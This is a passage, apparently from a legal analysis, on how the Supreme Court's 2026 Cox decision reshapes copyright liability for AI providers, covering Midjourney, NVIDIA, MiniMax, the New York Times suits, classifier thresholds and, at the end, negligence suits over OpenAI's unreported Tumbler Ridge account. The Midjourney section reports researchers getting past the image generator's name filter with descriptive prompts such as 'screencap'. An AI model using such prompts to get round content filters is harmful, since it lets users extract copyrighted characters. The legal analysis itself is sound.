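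Thomas made the rule sound more settled than it was. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, points out that for more than 50 years appeals courts had accepted knowledge plus a material contribution as enough for liability, and that Thomas did not discuss their decisions. Ochoa also thinks the majority failed to address the difference between a product and a service. Unlike Sony when it sold Betamax recorders, an internet provider can learn that a particular customer infringes, and must then decide whether to keep serving that customer.

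The objection is even stronger for a hosted model, since the provider handles every request and produces the answer on its own computers. But Thomas stated the rule for services in general, not just for companies that carry traffic. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) concludes that copyright owners will generally find it harder to hold AI companies liable for what users do.

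*Cox* also undermines the test of knowledge and simple measures that Judge Lee applied to Anthropic's guardrails in October 2025. The Fifth Circuit had used the same test against an internet provider in *UMG v. Grande*. On April 6 the Supreme Court vacated that decision and told the appeals court to reconsider it in light of *Cox*.

The test partly survives in California, however. The Ninth Circuit's *17.21 Secondary Liability*, a model jury instruction revised in June 2026, still lets a jury find contributory infringement if the defendant "knew or had reason to know" of the infringement and intentionally made a material contribution to it. The comment below the instruction quotes *Cox* and notes that mere knowledge does not prove intent. Model instructions are only guidance for trial judges, but a plaintiff could cite this one until the Ninth Circuit rules on the question.

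### Aiding and abetting, and the incentive to act

Thomas did not cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court considered whether social media companies were liable for failing to remove terrorists from their platforms. Only Justice Sotomayor used it, in a concurrence that Justice Jackson joined. She agreed that Cox should win, but thought the majority wrongly recognised only two forms of contributory liability. She would have asked whether Cox had aided and abetted its subscribers under the ordinary law of civil wrongs.

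The plaintiff in *Taamneh* alleged that the companies had aided an ISIS attack by hosting the group's posts, promoting them through algorithms and doing too little to find and remove its accounts. The Court held that a company aids and abets a wrong only if it consciously and culpably participates in it to help it succeed. The complaint did not allege that the companies had given ISIS special treatment, and their connection to the attack was remote. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Court rejected a similar claim by Mexico against gun manufacturers. The manufacturers knew that some dealers sold guns unlawfully to drug cartels, but Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew which dealers.

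Sotomayor reasoned that a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge that is specific enough. Her example was someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot another person. Cox had nothing like that knowledge, because each notice identified an internet connection but not the person using it. She called this "informational gap" fatal to the music companies' case.

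The gap is usually much smaller for an AI provider, which may have the user's requests and the model's answers stored under one account, and perhaps a reviewer's note about what the user was trying to do. People share accounts, and one infringement doesn't make the next one certain. Even so, if three more justices had agreed with Sotomayor, better monitoring would have made it easier to prove that a provider intended to help a particular infringer. The majority's rule largely spares providers that problem in copyright law. Sotomayor's reasoning could still matter in other kinds of cases, where aiding and abetting remains a possible claim.

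Sotomayor also objected that the ruling undermined an incentive Congress had created. Congress had offered internet providers a safe harbor if they adopted and reasonably implemented a policy of terminating repeat infringers. A company that faces no liability doesn't need a safe harbor, and Cox's lawyer conceded at oral argument that the provision would no longer do anything. Sotomayor wrote that Cox was now free to abandon its system for responding to notices. An internet provider could even sell a connection to a customer who said another company had cut him off for piracy.

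Thomas answered that the DMCA only creates defenses, and that a company's failure to qualify for one does not count against it. This is a sound reading of the statute, but it does not address her practical point. Ochoa expects the effect to be smaller for companies that host users' files. They may still face vicarious or direct liability, neither of which requires knowledge or intent, and the safe harbor protects them from both. He also thinks that removing files on request makes a company look better in court.

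### What a monitoring log is worth now

Suppose a chatbot provider's classifier keeps flagging an account whose user is extracting a novel chapter by chapter. In 2025, a court in California could have found that the provider had actual knowledge of the infringement once someone had reviewed the flags. The provider would then have had to take simple measures to stop it or risk contributory liability. The log could be used as evidence against the provider, but it also gave the provider a reason to act.

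After *Cox*, both effects are much weaker. The novelist can prove that the provider knew what the user was doing and still lose the contributory claim. On that claim, a provider that reads the log and closes the account is in much the same position as one that reads it and does nothing, or one that never kept a log.

Cox also gives companies less reason to avoid looking at what users do in order to deny knowledge, since knowledge of infringement alone is now not enough to make them liable. Willful blindness matters less too, because a copyright owner who proves knowledge still has to prove intent.

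Records can still hurt a company if they are evidence that it wanted to attract infringers, as StreamCast's song counts were in *Grokster*. An AI company would run a similar risk if its analysts reported that users loved making pictures of famous cartoon characters and its marketing staff then built a campaign around them. If a safety team used the same figures to improve a filter, that would be evidence for the company's defense.

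Guardrails can provide such evidence too. Thomas counted Cox's warnings, suspensions and terminations as repeated efforts to discourage infringement when he explained why Cox had not induced it. He did so even though Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers and its policy on repeat infringers had been too weak to qualify for the DMCA safe harbor. Judges had been far stricter about Napster's audio filter, but the cases don't conflict, because Napster was under an injunction and the policing rule belongs to vicarious liability. Even a mediocre enforcement programme seems to be good enough to help rebut a claim of inducement.

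Employees' opinions may also matter less. Music publishers had sued X, formerly Twitter, in Tennessee, and two days after the decision X filed its *Notice of Supreme Court Decision and Request for a Status Conference* (2026). X pointed out that Cox had won even though its employees had written things like "F the DMCA" in emails. X had an obvious interest in this reading, but Thomas did mention the employees' frustration in his account of the facts and gave it no weight in his analysis.

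Cox could have defeated the inducement claim without the warnings. Thomas had already noted that Sony had no evidence that Cox promoted infringement, and under his rule that was enough. An AI provider with no guardrails should also win if it has not encouraged infringement and its model has substantial lawful uses. Guardrails help when a plaintiff has some evidence of encouragement, such as a suggestive advertisement, because the missing filters in *Grokster* strengthened a case that already had such evidence. That benefit is probably too small to persuade a company to build an expensive monitoring system.

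### Ignored notices, scripts and Spider-Man

Trial judges soon had to apply *Cox* to companies that were not internet providers. In early rulings, three judges let the secondary claims proceed, at least in part. They were ruling on allegations, before any trial.

The first was *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, which federal judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong in California decided six days after *Cox*. Grecco's company said it had sent Twitter takedown notices covering 111 copyrighted works and Twitter had done nothing. Twitter asked for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based only on the parties' written claims and answers. Frimpong agreed that the claims over 38 works were filed too late, but let the direct, contributory and vicarious claims over the others go ahead.

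The judge applied the old test of knowledge and simple measures. She distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Twitter had notice of specific infringing material and "took no action" to remove it. In *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, Goldman (2026) suspects that she had written most of the opinion before the Supreme Court ruled. He finds the footnote unconvincing because Cox had also received plenty of notices. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), a law firm, distinguishes a company that at least tried to discourage infringement from one that allegedly ignored it, and suggests that an active compliance programme puts a defendant in a better position.

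That may be a good prediction of how judges will react, but it is hard to reconcile with Thomas's rule. Frimpong found that failing to remove the photographs did not show that Twitter aimed to promote infringement, so Grecco could not prove inducement. Twitter also has substantial lawful uses. Under the majority's reasoning, those two points should have defeated the contributory claim, so a company should not conclude from *Grecco* that ignoring notices is still enough to prove contributory infringement.

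*Nazemian v. NVIDIA* is easier to reconcile with *Cox*. NVIDIA distributes NeMo Megatron, a toolkit for building language models. Three authors alleged that the toolkit included scripts to download and prepare The Pile, a training dataset that contained pirated books. In a brief on *Cox*, NVIDIA (2026) argued that it had never marketed the toolkit as a way to obtain copyrighted works, and that a customer could download the dataset only by choosing to modify a script. On May 5 Judge Jon Tigar refused to dismiss the contributory claim. He considered the scripts separately from the toolkit and found it plausible that they had no lawful use.

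The authors also had to allege that NVIDIA knew of infringement, and Tigar held that they had (Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026)). He dismissed their vicarious infringement claim but allowed them to try again (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026)). NVIDIA may still prove that customers had lawful reasons to download The Pile, which contains much more than books.

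Under Tigar's approach, a general-purpose AI company cannot rely only on the many lawful uses of its product as a whole. A plaintiff can pick out one feature and argue that it has no use except infringement. Monitoring could help the company, because a log of people using the feature lawfully would be strong evidence against that argument.

In *Disney v. MiniMax*, the studios had the sort of evidence the Supreme Court relied on in *Grokster*. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax, which makes Hailuo AI, a Chinese service that generates images and videos. According to the law firm Offit Kurman, the studios alleged that MiniMax used clips of their characters in its promotional material and sponsored tutorials on making content such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park".

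MiniMax's Singapore affiliate Nanonoble argued that *Cox* ruled out contributory liability (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney's copyright claims* (2026)). Judge Stanley Blumenfeld denied the motions to dismiss on May 22, writing that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement" (quoted in MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026)).

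The authors suing NVIDIA pointed to what it had built, and the studios suing MiniMax pointed to what it had advertised. Neither claim relied on what the company had learned by monitoring users.

### The newspapers give up their claim about ChatGPT's users

In April 2025, Judge Stein in New York allowed the Times's contributory infringement claim to proceed on the theory of material contribution that *Cox* later rejected. In June 2026, OpenAI asked him to rule against the Times and other plaintiffs on that claim (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times' contributory infringement claims fails under Supreme Court's standard*).

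In *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), dated June 25, The New York Times offered to drop its claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to infringement by people who used the models. It also asked for permission to rewrite a separate claim against Microsoft to allege that Microsoft had induced OpenAI's own infringement and given OpenAI tools tailored to infringing. A group of newspapers led by the Daily News (2026) made a parallel request.

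On August 6 Stein refused to let the newspapers add the new theories against Microsoft, because they had not shown good cause for adding them so late (MLex's *US judge denies motion to amend contributory infringement claims against Microsoft* (2026)). He dismissed with prejudice their claims based on users' infringement. He also dismissed with prejudice most of the contributory claim by Ziff Davis, a digital publisher, but left open the part he had previously put on hold, which concerns certain models, including GPT-5 (order quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*).

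Stein therefore never decided how *Cox* applies to a chatbot. The newspapers had long been gathering evidence from OpenAI, but they did not ask to allege that it had encouraged users to copy articles. They may have had little evidence of that, or they may have thought they could win without it. Their direct infringement claims do not depend on what users did or what OpenAI knew about them.

OpenAI's logs were still important evidence. On March 9, before *Cox*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million output logs that predated its filter to block copies of protected books and news articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). The newspapers can search such logs for copies of their articles without proving that anyone at OpenAI read the logs.

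### Suing developers for their own copying

To prove direct infringement, a copyright owner has to show that it owns the work, that someone violated one of its exclusive rights, and that the defendant caused the violation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026) sets out these elements in a case against Meta. The owner doesn't have to show that the defendant knew about the violation or intended it, so plaintiffs have a good reason to claim direct infringement now that contributory infringement is so hard to prove.

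The simplest direct claim concerns how a developer got its training data. In the Meta case, two companies that own adult films alleged that Meta had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol, to obtain at least 2,396 of their films for training AI. Meta said that any of its many employees, contractors or visitors could have downloaded them. Judge Lee, who also has the *Concord* case, was not persuaded and let all the claims go ahead on June 11. She found that similar downloads from several internet addresses on the same days plausibly suggested a coordinated effort to gather data. The direct claim does not depend on what people later did with Meta's models.

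Copyright owners were already bringing such claims before *Cox*. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, and authors were suing OpenAI for downloading books from pirate libraries (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025)). The Supreme Court's decision gave other plaintiffs another reason to do the same.

Outputs are more difficult because the user asks for the copy and the model produces it. The two sides in *Concord* disagree about whether the user or the developer is the direct infringer. In December 2025, Stein held that claims about infringing outputs in the OpenAI litigation could survive an early challenge (Sookman, in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*), but courts have not settled who makes the copy.

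Rulings on hosting companies conflict. In *Grecco*, Judge Frimpong treated Twitter's failure to remove photographs as its own act of displaying them. Goldman thinks this is wrong, but recognizes that it lets a plaintiff avoid *Cox* by treating an ignored notice as direct infringement. In June another California judge, in *Art Records v. YouTube*, rejected the argument that YouTube's refusal of takedown requests was deliberate conduct of this kind. A chatbot provider is in a weaker position than either company because its model generates the text or image itself, whereas Twitter and YouTube stored what users uploaded.

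If courts decide that the provider makes the copy, its knowledge of what users are doing will matter much less to whether it is liable, but could still affect how much it has to pay. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For the 499 songs in the first *Concord* suit, the maximum would rise from about $15 million to about $75 million. If a provider had a report of lyrics getting past its filter and did nothing for months, a plaintiff could use that to argue that the infringement was willful. Ochoa infers from *Cox* that merely knowing of someone else's infringement is not willful, but that would not help a provider that a court had found to be the infringer.

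Direct liability also gives providers a stronger reason to build good guardrails than contributory liability now does. If Claude refuses to reproduce a song, there is no infringing output for which Anthropic could be liable. But the law sets damages per work, not per copy, so a provider whose filter blocks 99 of 100 attempts to get the same song may still owe damages for that song. The provider could then use its record of blocked attempts to argue for an award near the bottom of the range.

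## The policing rule applied to AI services after Cox

*Cox* requires proof of intent only for contributory infringement, so a company can still be vicariously liable for infringement it neither intended nor knew about. *Napster*'s policing rule is part of vicarious liability, and is now the main reason under secondary copyright law for an AI provider to look for infringing users and stop them. The pending case that comes closest to testing the rule is the film studios' suit against Midjourney, which sells an image generator by subscription.

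### The vicarious claim against Cox

The vicarious claim against Cox failed in the Fourth Circuit in 2024 because Cox charged a flat monthly fee. The music companies had argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online to preserve subscription revenue, as Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) explains. Cox may well have done so, but the revenue came from selling internet access, and subscribers paid the same whether or not they downloaded pirated songs.

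According to Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the music companies asked the Supreme Court to review this ruling, but the Court granted only Cox's petition on the contributory claim. The Court does not endorse a ruling by declining to review it, so courts outside the Fourth Circuit can still read the financial interest requirement more generously.

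### Whether Cox weakens vicarious liability

SCOTUSblog notes that Justice Thomas mentioned vicarious liability only as the other category of secondary liability the Court had recognised. Ochoa still thinks the opinion "may be helpful" to defendants facing vicarious claims. They could argue that Thomas was reluctant to expand a liability that Congress had not written into the Copyright Act, and that judges created vicarious liability too. It also seems odd to excuse a provider that knowingly serves an infringer and then hold it liable under a doctrine that doesn't require knowledge.

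This is less odd than it looks, because vicarious liability requires control and profit, and contributory liability does not. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without having intended it. There is also some evidence that Congress approved of vicarious liability. Ochoa quotes a House committee report on the 1976 Copyright Act that called the liability of "related or vicarious infringers" well established. The committee had rejected an amendment to exempt the proprietors of an establishment from liability for an independent contractor's infringement. But the committee also meant the Act to cover contributory infringers, and Thomas narrowed their liability anyway.

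Trial judges have so far kept the old test for vicarious liability. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* summarises a 2026 ruling on 243 songs, many of them recorded by Eminem, that Meta allegedly offered without a licence in the music libraries of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The judge relied partly on *Cox* to dismiss the contributory claim, but applied the traditional elements of control and financial benefit to the vicarious claim. The publishers satisfied the control element by alleging that Meta had the power to "stop or limit" the infringement. They failed on financial benefit because they had not connected Meta's advertising and subscription revenue to their songs in particular.

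If other judges follow this approach, plaintiffs will find it easy to allege control and much harder to allege a financial interest.

### What Midjourney can do about its users

In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, alleging in their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) that a subscriber who asks for Darth Vader or the Minions receives a high-quality picture of them. The studios mainly claim that Midjourney itself directly infringed their copyrights. They plead secondary liability only in the alternative, in case Midjourney argues that its subscribers make the copies. Warner Bros. brought a similar suit in September, and the court later consolidated the two.

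The first element of vicarious liability has two parts, a right to supervise users and a practical ability to do so. In its answer to the complaint, Midjourney (2025) conceded most of what the studios need to prove the right to supervise. It admitted that its terms of service let it terminate repeat infringers' accounts and state that it will block some text inputs automatically. It also admitted having "the right and ability to moderate user prompts", but denied that it could supervise or control the alleged infringement. Most providers of hosted models probably have a similar right, because they must reserve the power to suspend accounts if they want to ban spammers or malware writers.

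The company can more easily dispute its ability to stop infringement. A provider that hosts the model can refuse a request, withhold a picture or close an account, but these measures work only if it can tell which ones to act on. Closing an account also comes after the copying, and the user may open another.

Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) summarised Midjourney's position that it can't actively police its tens of millions of users and relies on notices from copyright owners. Midjourney already uses software to screen prompts for nudity and violence, so the number of users is a weak objection on its own. Midjourney makes a better argument in its answer, where it wrote that it "cannot know whether any particular image is infringing" without notice from the owner and information about how someone uses the image. Lack of knowledge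 is no defense to a vicarious claim, but a company that can't recognise infringement may have no practical ability to stop it.

The studios propose rejecting prompts that ask for their characters and screening pictures before users see them. A prompt filter that looks for names would have the same weakness as Napster's file-name filter. The studios themselves cite an article by Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, and Reid Southen, a film artist, who obtained the Minions by asking for a "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls". They also got Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa from *Frozen* by typing only "screencap". To catch these, Midjourney would have to examine the pictures, much as Napster eventually had to examine the sound of the recordings.

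These examples help the direct infringement claim because they suggest that the model copies films without anyone asking it to. They are less useful for the vicarious claim, which requires an infringing user, because someone who typed "screencap" hardly seems responsible for a picture of Elsa.

### What Midjourney earns from infringement

A financial interest can come from payment for the infringing use or from customers whom the infringing material attracts. Cox charged a flat fee, so it earned the same whether or not a subscriber infringed. In *Concord*, by contrast, the publishers alleged that Anthropic earned money each time a user asked for their lyrics. Midjourney is between the two because it sells subscriptions, and the more expensive plans include more images and features. Another picture of Shrek earns it nothing if the subscriber is within the plan's limit, but a subscriber who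 makes many such pictures may upgrade.

The studios have stronger evidence that their characters attract customers. Midjourney's website has a searchable "Explore" page of images made for its users. The studios allege that searching it for "Yoda" or "Buzz Lightyear" brings up rows of infringing pictures, and that the page displays their prompts. They also cite Reddit posts in which users show off such pictures and trade instructions for making them. Midjourney admitted that it had nearly 21 million subscribers as of September 2024 and revenue of more than $200 million in 2023, but denied that people come to it to infringe or to make pictures of the studios' characters.

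A novelist would find it harder to hold the provider of a general-purpose chatbot liable under the policing rule. Many people subscribe to write code or draft emails, and under the reasoning in *Eight Mile*, she would have to show some connection between the subscription revenue and her novels. The same company might face more risk of liability when it sells access to the same model through a programming interface and charges for each request. The rule therefore gives a provider more or less reason to monitor depending on how it charges, even though a copied chapter harms the novelist equally in both cases.

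### A nudity filter as proof of control

The studios cite Midjourney's existing safety features as evidence that it can control what its model produces. A user who asks for violence or nudity may receive a message that the "AI Moderator is unsure about this prompt" and that the moderation "might have gotten confused". The studios argue that Midjourney chose not to use this control for copyright. Midjourney admitted that it had no measures specific to the studios' works, but denied that the law requires any.

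In *Concord*, the publishers used a guardrail against song lyrics to argue that Anthropic knew about the copying of lyrics. Midjourney's nudity filter is evidence only that the company could have blocked images of Darth Vader, not that it knew about them. A plaintiff can therefore use almost any content filter to argue that a company could have blocked infringing material, whatever harm the filter was meant to prevent. Keeping fewer records would not help the company much, because the plaintiff needs to prove only that the filter exists and works.

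The filter is decent evidence that Midjourney could refuse prompts containing a listed name, but much weaker evidence that it could tell infringing pictures from lawful ones. Nudity is visible in a picture, whereas infringement also depends on who owns the character, whether the user has permission and whether the use is fair.

Midjourney can cite the error message to show that automated moderation is unreliable. The studios can reply that the same message shows Midjourney blocks requests that might involve nudity, and so already accepts some false alarms for a purpose it considers important.

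A new company that hosts its model would gain as little from never building filters as from removing ones it already had. A lawyer might suggest not building them so that the company can later deny being able to filter, but copyright owners would point to the filters that its competitors use. The company would also have to do without a nudity filter, which most companies want for reasons unrelated to copyright. The advice makes more sense for a company that has not yet decided whether to host, since releasing the model's files removes much of the company's control along with the filters.

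The lawyer Yelena Ambartsumian told Bloomberg Government that using such filters to enforce copyright would move Midjourney closer to Sony's lawful video recorder and further from Grokster. She is right about intent, because a company that blocks infringement is unlikely to be encouraging it. But filters also give Midjourney control over its users, which Sony lacked because it had no contact with its customers after the sale. A filter can therefore help defeat a contributory claim while establishing the control that a vicarious claim requires. The company would then answer the vicarious claim by arguing that it used the filter well.

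### Whether a provider must build what it lacks

A provider might host a popular model, charge for each request and have no system for detecting infringement. It could argue that *Napster* limits its duty to its "current architecture", which does not sort lawful requests from unlawful ones. *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* supports this, because the Ninth Circuit did not fault Google for lacking image-recognition technology. In *Grokster* the same court found no independent duty to police. On this view, a court judges the service as it exists, and the provider does not owe damages for failing to invent a detector.

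A copyright owner has a good argument based on the architecture of a hosted model. The provider's computers must process the whole prompt and generate the whole answer, so the contents are already on the provider's premises. Napster's servers handled file names but never received the music, so the Ninth Circuit treated the contents of the files as outside Napster's premises. Adding a classifier to a hosted model would change how closely the provider examines contents it already has. In 2002 the Ninth Circuit was not persuaded by a similar objection that Napster made to its audio filter.

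The comparison with Google also favours the copyright owner. Google would have had to compare every image on the internet with every copyrighted one. Midjourney would have to check only the images it generates, and it could start with the characters named in the studios' letters. The studios say that other AI services already screen prompts and outputs. If that is true, Midjourney would not have to invent a screening method, although a filter that suits one model may not work as well on another.

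The copyright owner has the better argument about inexpensive, familiar measures. A provider that hosts a model and profits from infringement takes a serious risk if it won't even check prompts against a list of names that owners have sent it. The provider has the better argument about detection methods that nobody has made reliable, particularly when the claim is for damages over past infringement. No court has yet decided either question for a generative model.

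The studios have asked for an injunction barring Midjourney from offering its image and video services "without appropriate copyright protection measures". A judge who found infringement could order a filter, as Patel did in 2001, without deciding whether Midjourney should have had one earlier.

Midjourney also claims protection under the DMCA safe harbors, which do not depend on monitoring. It says the studios should have used its takedown procedure to identify specific images and their web addresses. If a safe harbor applied, Midjourney would owe no damages on the vicarious claim, whatever the policing rule requires. The lawyers interviewed by Bloomberg Government disagreed about whether one should apply. "YouTube didn't create the work," said one of them, Robert Rosenberg. "Midjourney created the work." The Explore page looks more like hosting than the generator does, so the defense might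 succeed for the page but fail for the generator. Taking down an image does not stop the generator from producing the same character for the next user who asks.

### Fullest extent and false alarms

*Napster*'s phrase "to its fullest extent" is hard to apply to a classifier, which scores each request and blocks those above a threshold the provider chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more infringement but also blocks more lawful users, and no setting is obviously the fullest.

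Suppose an image service receives 10 million requests a day, and 1 percent of them would produce infringing pictures. A classifier that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the lawful requests would stop 95,000 infringing pictures, miss 5,000 and block 99,000 lawful ones. If engineers lowered the threshold so that it caught 99 percent but wrongly flagged 5 percent, it would stop another 4,000 infringing pictures and block another 396,000 lawful ones. These figures are invented, but when infringement is rare, even a classifier with a low rate of false alarms can block more lawful requests than infringing ones.

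Read literally, the policing rule favours the lower threshold, because the judges did not say that a service may weigh its lawful users' interests against the copyright owner's. Napster had to block the works on the plaintiffs' lists even though its filter also removed music that nobody had listed. This overblocking was less troubling than it would be for an AI service, because most of the files on Napster were infringing.

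A classifier that recognised Darth Vader perfectly would still make mistakes in detecting infringement. Midjourney says that people have lawful reasons to make pictures of famous characters, including non-commercial fan art, experimentation, social commentary and criticism. Another lawyer, Randall McCarthy, told Bloomberg Government that users may alter a generated picture before using it. Midjourney probably overstates the point, since fan art is not automatically fair use and copying a character can infringe even if the copy stays private. But a provider that blocks every picture of Darth Vader will certainly block some lawful ones.

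A court could soften the rule by relying on *Napster*, which condemns turning a blind eye to "detectable" infringement. A provider could argue that a request with a middling score is merely suspicious, not detectable infringement. The court might then require the provider to block clear cases and have people review some of the doubtful ones. This seems the most workable reading, though a plaintiff would object that it lets the provider decide what counts as detectable by setting the threshold.

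Anderson proposes replacing the *Sony* rule with a standard borrowed from product liability law. A developer would be liable if it passed up a reasonable alternative design or process that could have reduced infringement. A court could consider whether the developer filtered inputs and outputs, closed repeat infringers' accounts and tried to break its own safeguards before release. It might even treat a refusal to let outside researchers study the model as unreasonable.

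Under such a standard, a provider could defend its threshold by showing how many lawful users a stricter one would block. Anderson concedes that courts would struggle to determine which measures were available and reasonable at a given time, because the technology changes quickly and companies are secretive about it. The evidence would come largely from providers' own monitoring and testing, so a company that had measured its errors could defend itself better. But this standard is only a proposal, and a provider sued in California today still has to address the words "fullest extent".

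### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model has a much simpler defense. Like Grokster and StreamCast, it has no practical ability to supervise people who have downloaded its files.

A licence could complicate this defense. Suppose a developer lets anyone download its model but forbids infringing uses and reserves the right to terminate the licence. The developer then has a legal right to object, as Google had under its advertising contracts, but the user can keep running the files. *Perfect 10* also requires a practical ability to stop or limit the infringement, so the licence alone should not be enough. The result might differ if the software had to contact the developer's computers to keep working, because the developer could then switch it off.

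The studios also allege that Midjourney could control infringement because it chose its training data and could have left their films out. This theory could reach open models, since every developer that trains a model makes such choices, whether or not it later releases the files. But the theory challenges how the company designed its product, while vicarious liability concerns supervising someone else. Posner's point in *Aimster* also applies here, since the Supreme Court did not hold Sony liable for a recorder design it could have changed. The theory fits better with a claim that the developer itself infringed copyright during training.

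A developer that gives its model away will usually lack a direct financial interest too, though a plaintiff might argue that the free model attracts customers to a paid service. If the developer also runs the model for paying customers, it has control over only those customers, not the people who downloaded it. Another company that hosts the model would be subject to the policing rule for its own users. The rule therefore encourages whoever runs the model to monitor its use, but gives the developer of an open model almost no reason to build safeguards into the files.

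### Midjourney's motion

In July 2026, Midjourney asked Judge Kronstadt for partial judgment on the pleadings. Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reports Midjourney's argument that the contributory claim must fail after *Cox* because the company had not encouraged users to produce copyrighted material. OpenAI had used the same strategy successfully in New York, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment*.

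The studios replied in August that the motion did not address their vicarious liability theory and that, even on inducement, they had alleged plenty about Midjourney's intent (MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026)). They are right about vicarious liability. Their complaint puts both theories in a single claim for secondary infringement, but proving that Midjourney never encouraged infringement would not answer the allegation that it could have stopped its subscribers and profited by not doing so. Midjourney replied on August 25, again arguing that the studios had not alleged the "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement that the Supreme Court requires (MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026)).

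No ruling on the motion had emerged by early December, and the case was still moving toward trial on its other claims. On September 29, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreed procedure under which Midjourney must copy the image and video data used to train versions 4 through 8 of its models into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). That evidence mostly concerns Midjourney's own copying. If the studios prove that Midjourney is also directly liable for the pictures, they will not need their alternative claim, and the court may never have to decide how thoroughly Midjourney should have policed its subscribers.

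## Injury suits against chatbot makers and the use of monitoring records, 2025 and 2026

People who sue chatbot makers over injuries or deaths rely mostly on negligence, which is carelessness that causes harm, and product liability, which makes a company answer for injuries from a defective product. *Napster* is a copyright case and does not govern these suits. Neither negligence nor product liability has a policing rule, and *Cox*'s requirement of intent does not apply to them. But a judge must still decide whether the company should have been monitoring its users, and a plaintiff who finds a flag in the company's records will use it to prove what the company knew.

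A provider's knowledge matters more in these injury suits than it now does in contributory infringement claims. A family that proves a provider knew, or should have known, that a user was dangerous has established much of a negligence case, but it may still fail to show that the provider had a duty to act.

### Duty and foreseeability

A plaintiff suing for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, broke it, and caused an injury by doing so. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised the risk. Judges consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, and juries consider it when deciding whether the defendant was careless.

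A company ordinarily owes a duty of care for risks its own conduct creates. It usually has no duty to rescue a stranger or control what somebody else does, even if it can foresee the harm. A man who overhears another customer in a bar planning a shooting ought to call the police, but in most American states the victims cannot sue him if he doesn't.

Plaintiffs can describe the same events as harm caused by OpenAI's own product, because ChatGPT encouraged a user or helped plan an attack, or as OpenAI's failure to report a dangerous user. Only the failure-to-report claim needs an exception to the rule. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court told judges to look first for an exception, such as a special relationship, and only then to ask whether policy reasons should limit the duty.

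### What OpenAI did about the Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 because of her conversations about gun violence, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI banned the account after deciding not to tell the police, and she opened a second one. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then six people at the local secondary school, and then herself.

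Families of the Tumbler Ridge shooting victims filed the first seven suits in April (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026)). Survivors filed 30 more in September, bringing the total to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier blamed the new suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). Later that month, the province filed its own suit in federal court in San Francisco, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product.

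British Columbia alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team urged the company to contact the police, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other senior executives rejected the recommendation. The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. The survivors who sued in September blame OpenAI's global affairs team for overruling the recommendation. Both accounts could be true, but who made the decision matters for damages, because California generally allows punitive damages against a corporation only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrongful conduct or approved it.

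OpenAI does not dispute that it flagged the shooter's account, had people review it, banned it and did not report it to the police. Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge last spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). OpenAI and the plaintiffs disagree about how serious the conversations looked at the time and what OpenAI's staff recommended.

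It is less clear what the company has changed. British Columbia says Altman promised reforms but OpenAI never followed through. In the 2026 description of its procedures, OpenAI gives a standard for police reports that is close to the one O'Leary's letter to the Canadian government gave for the 2025 decision, so any change in practice depends largely on how readily reviewers now treat a risk as imminent. The province wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI detects and responds to threats of violence. If it wins such an order, OpenAI will be legally required to monitor, as Napster was after Judge Patel's injunction.

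### A therapist's duty to protect

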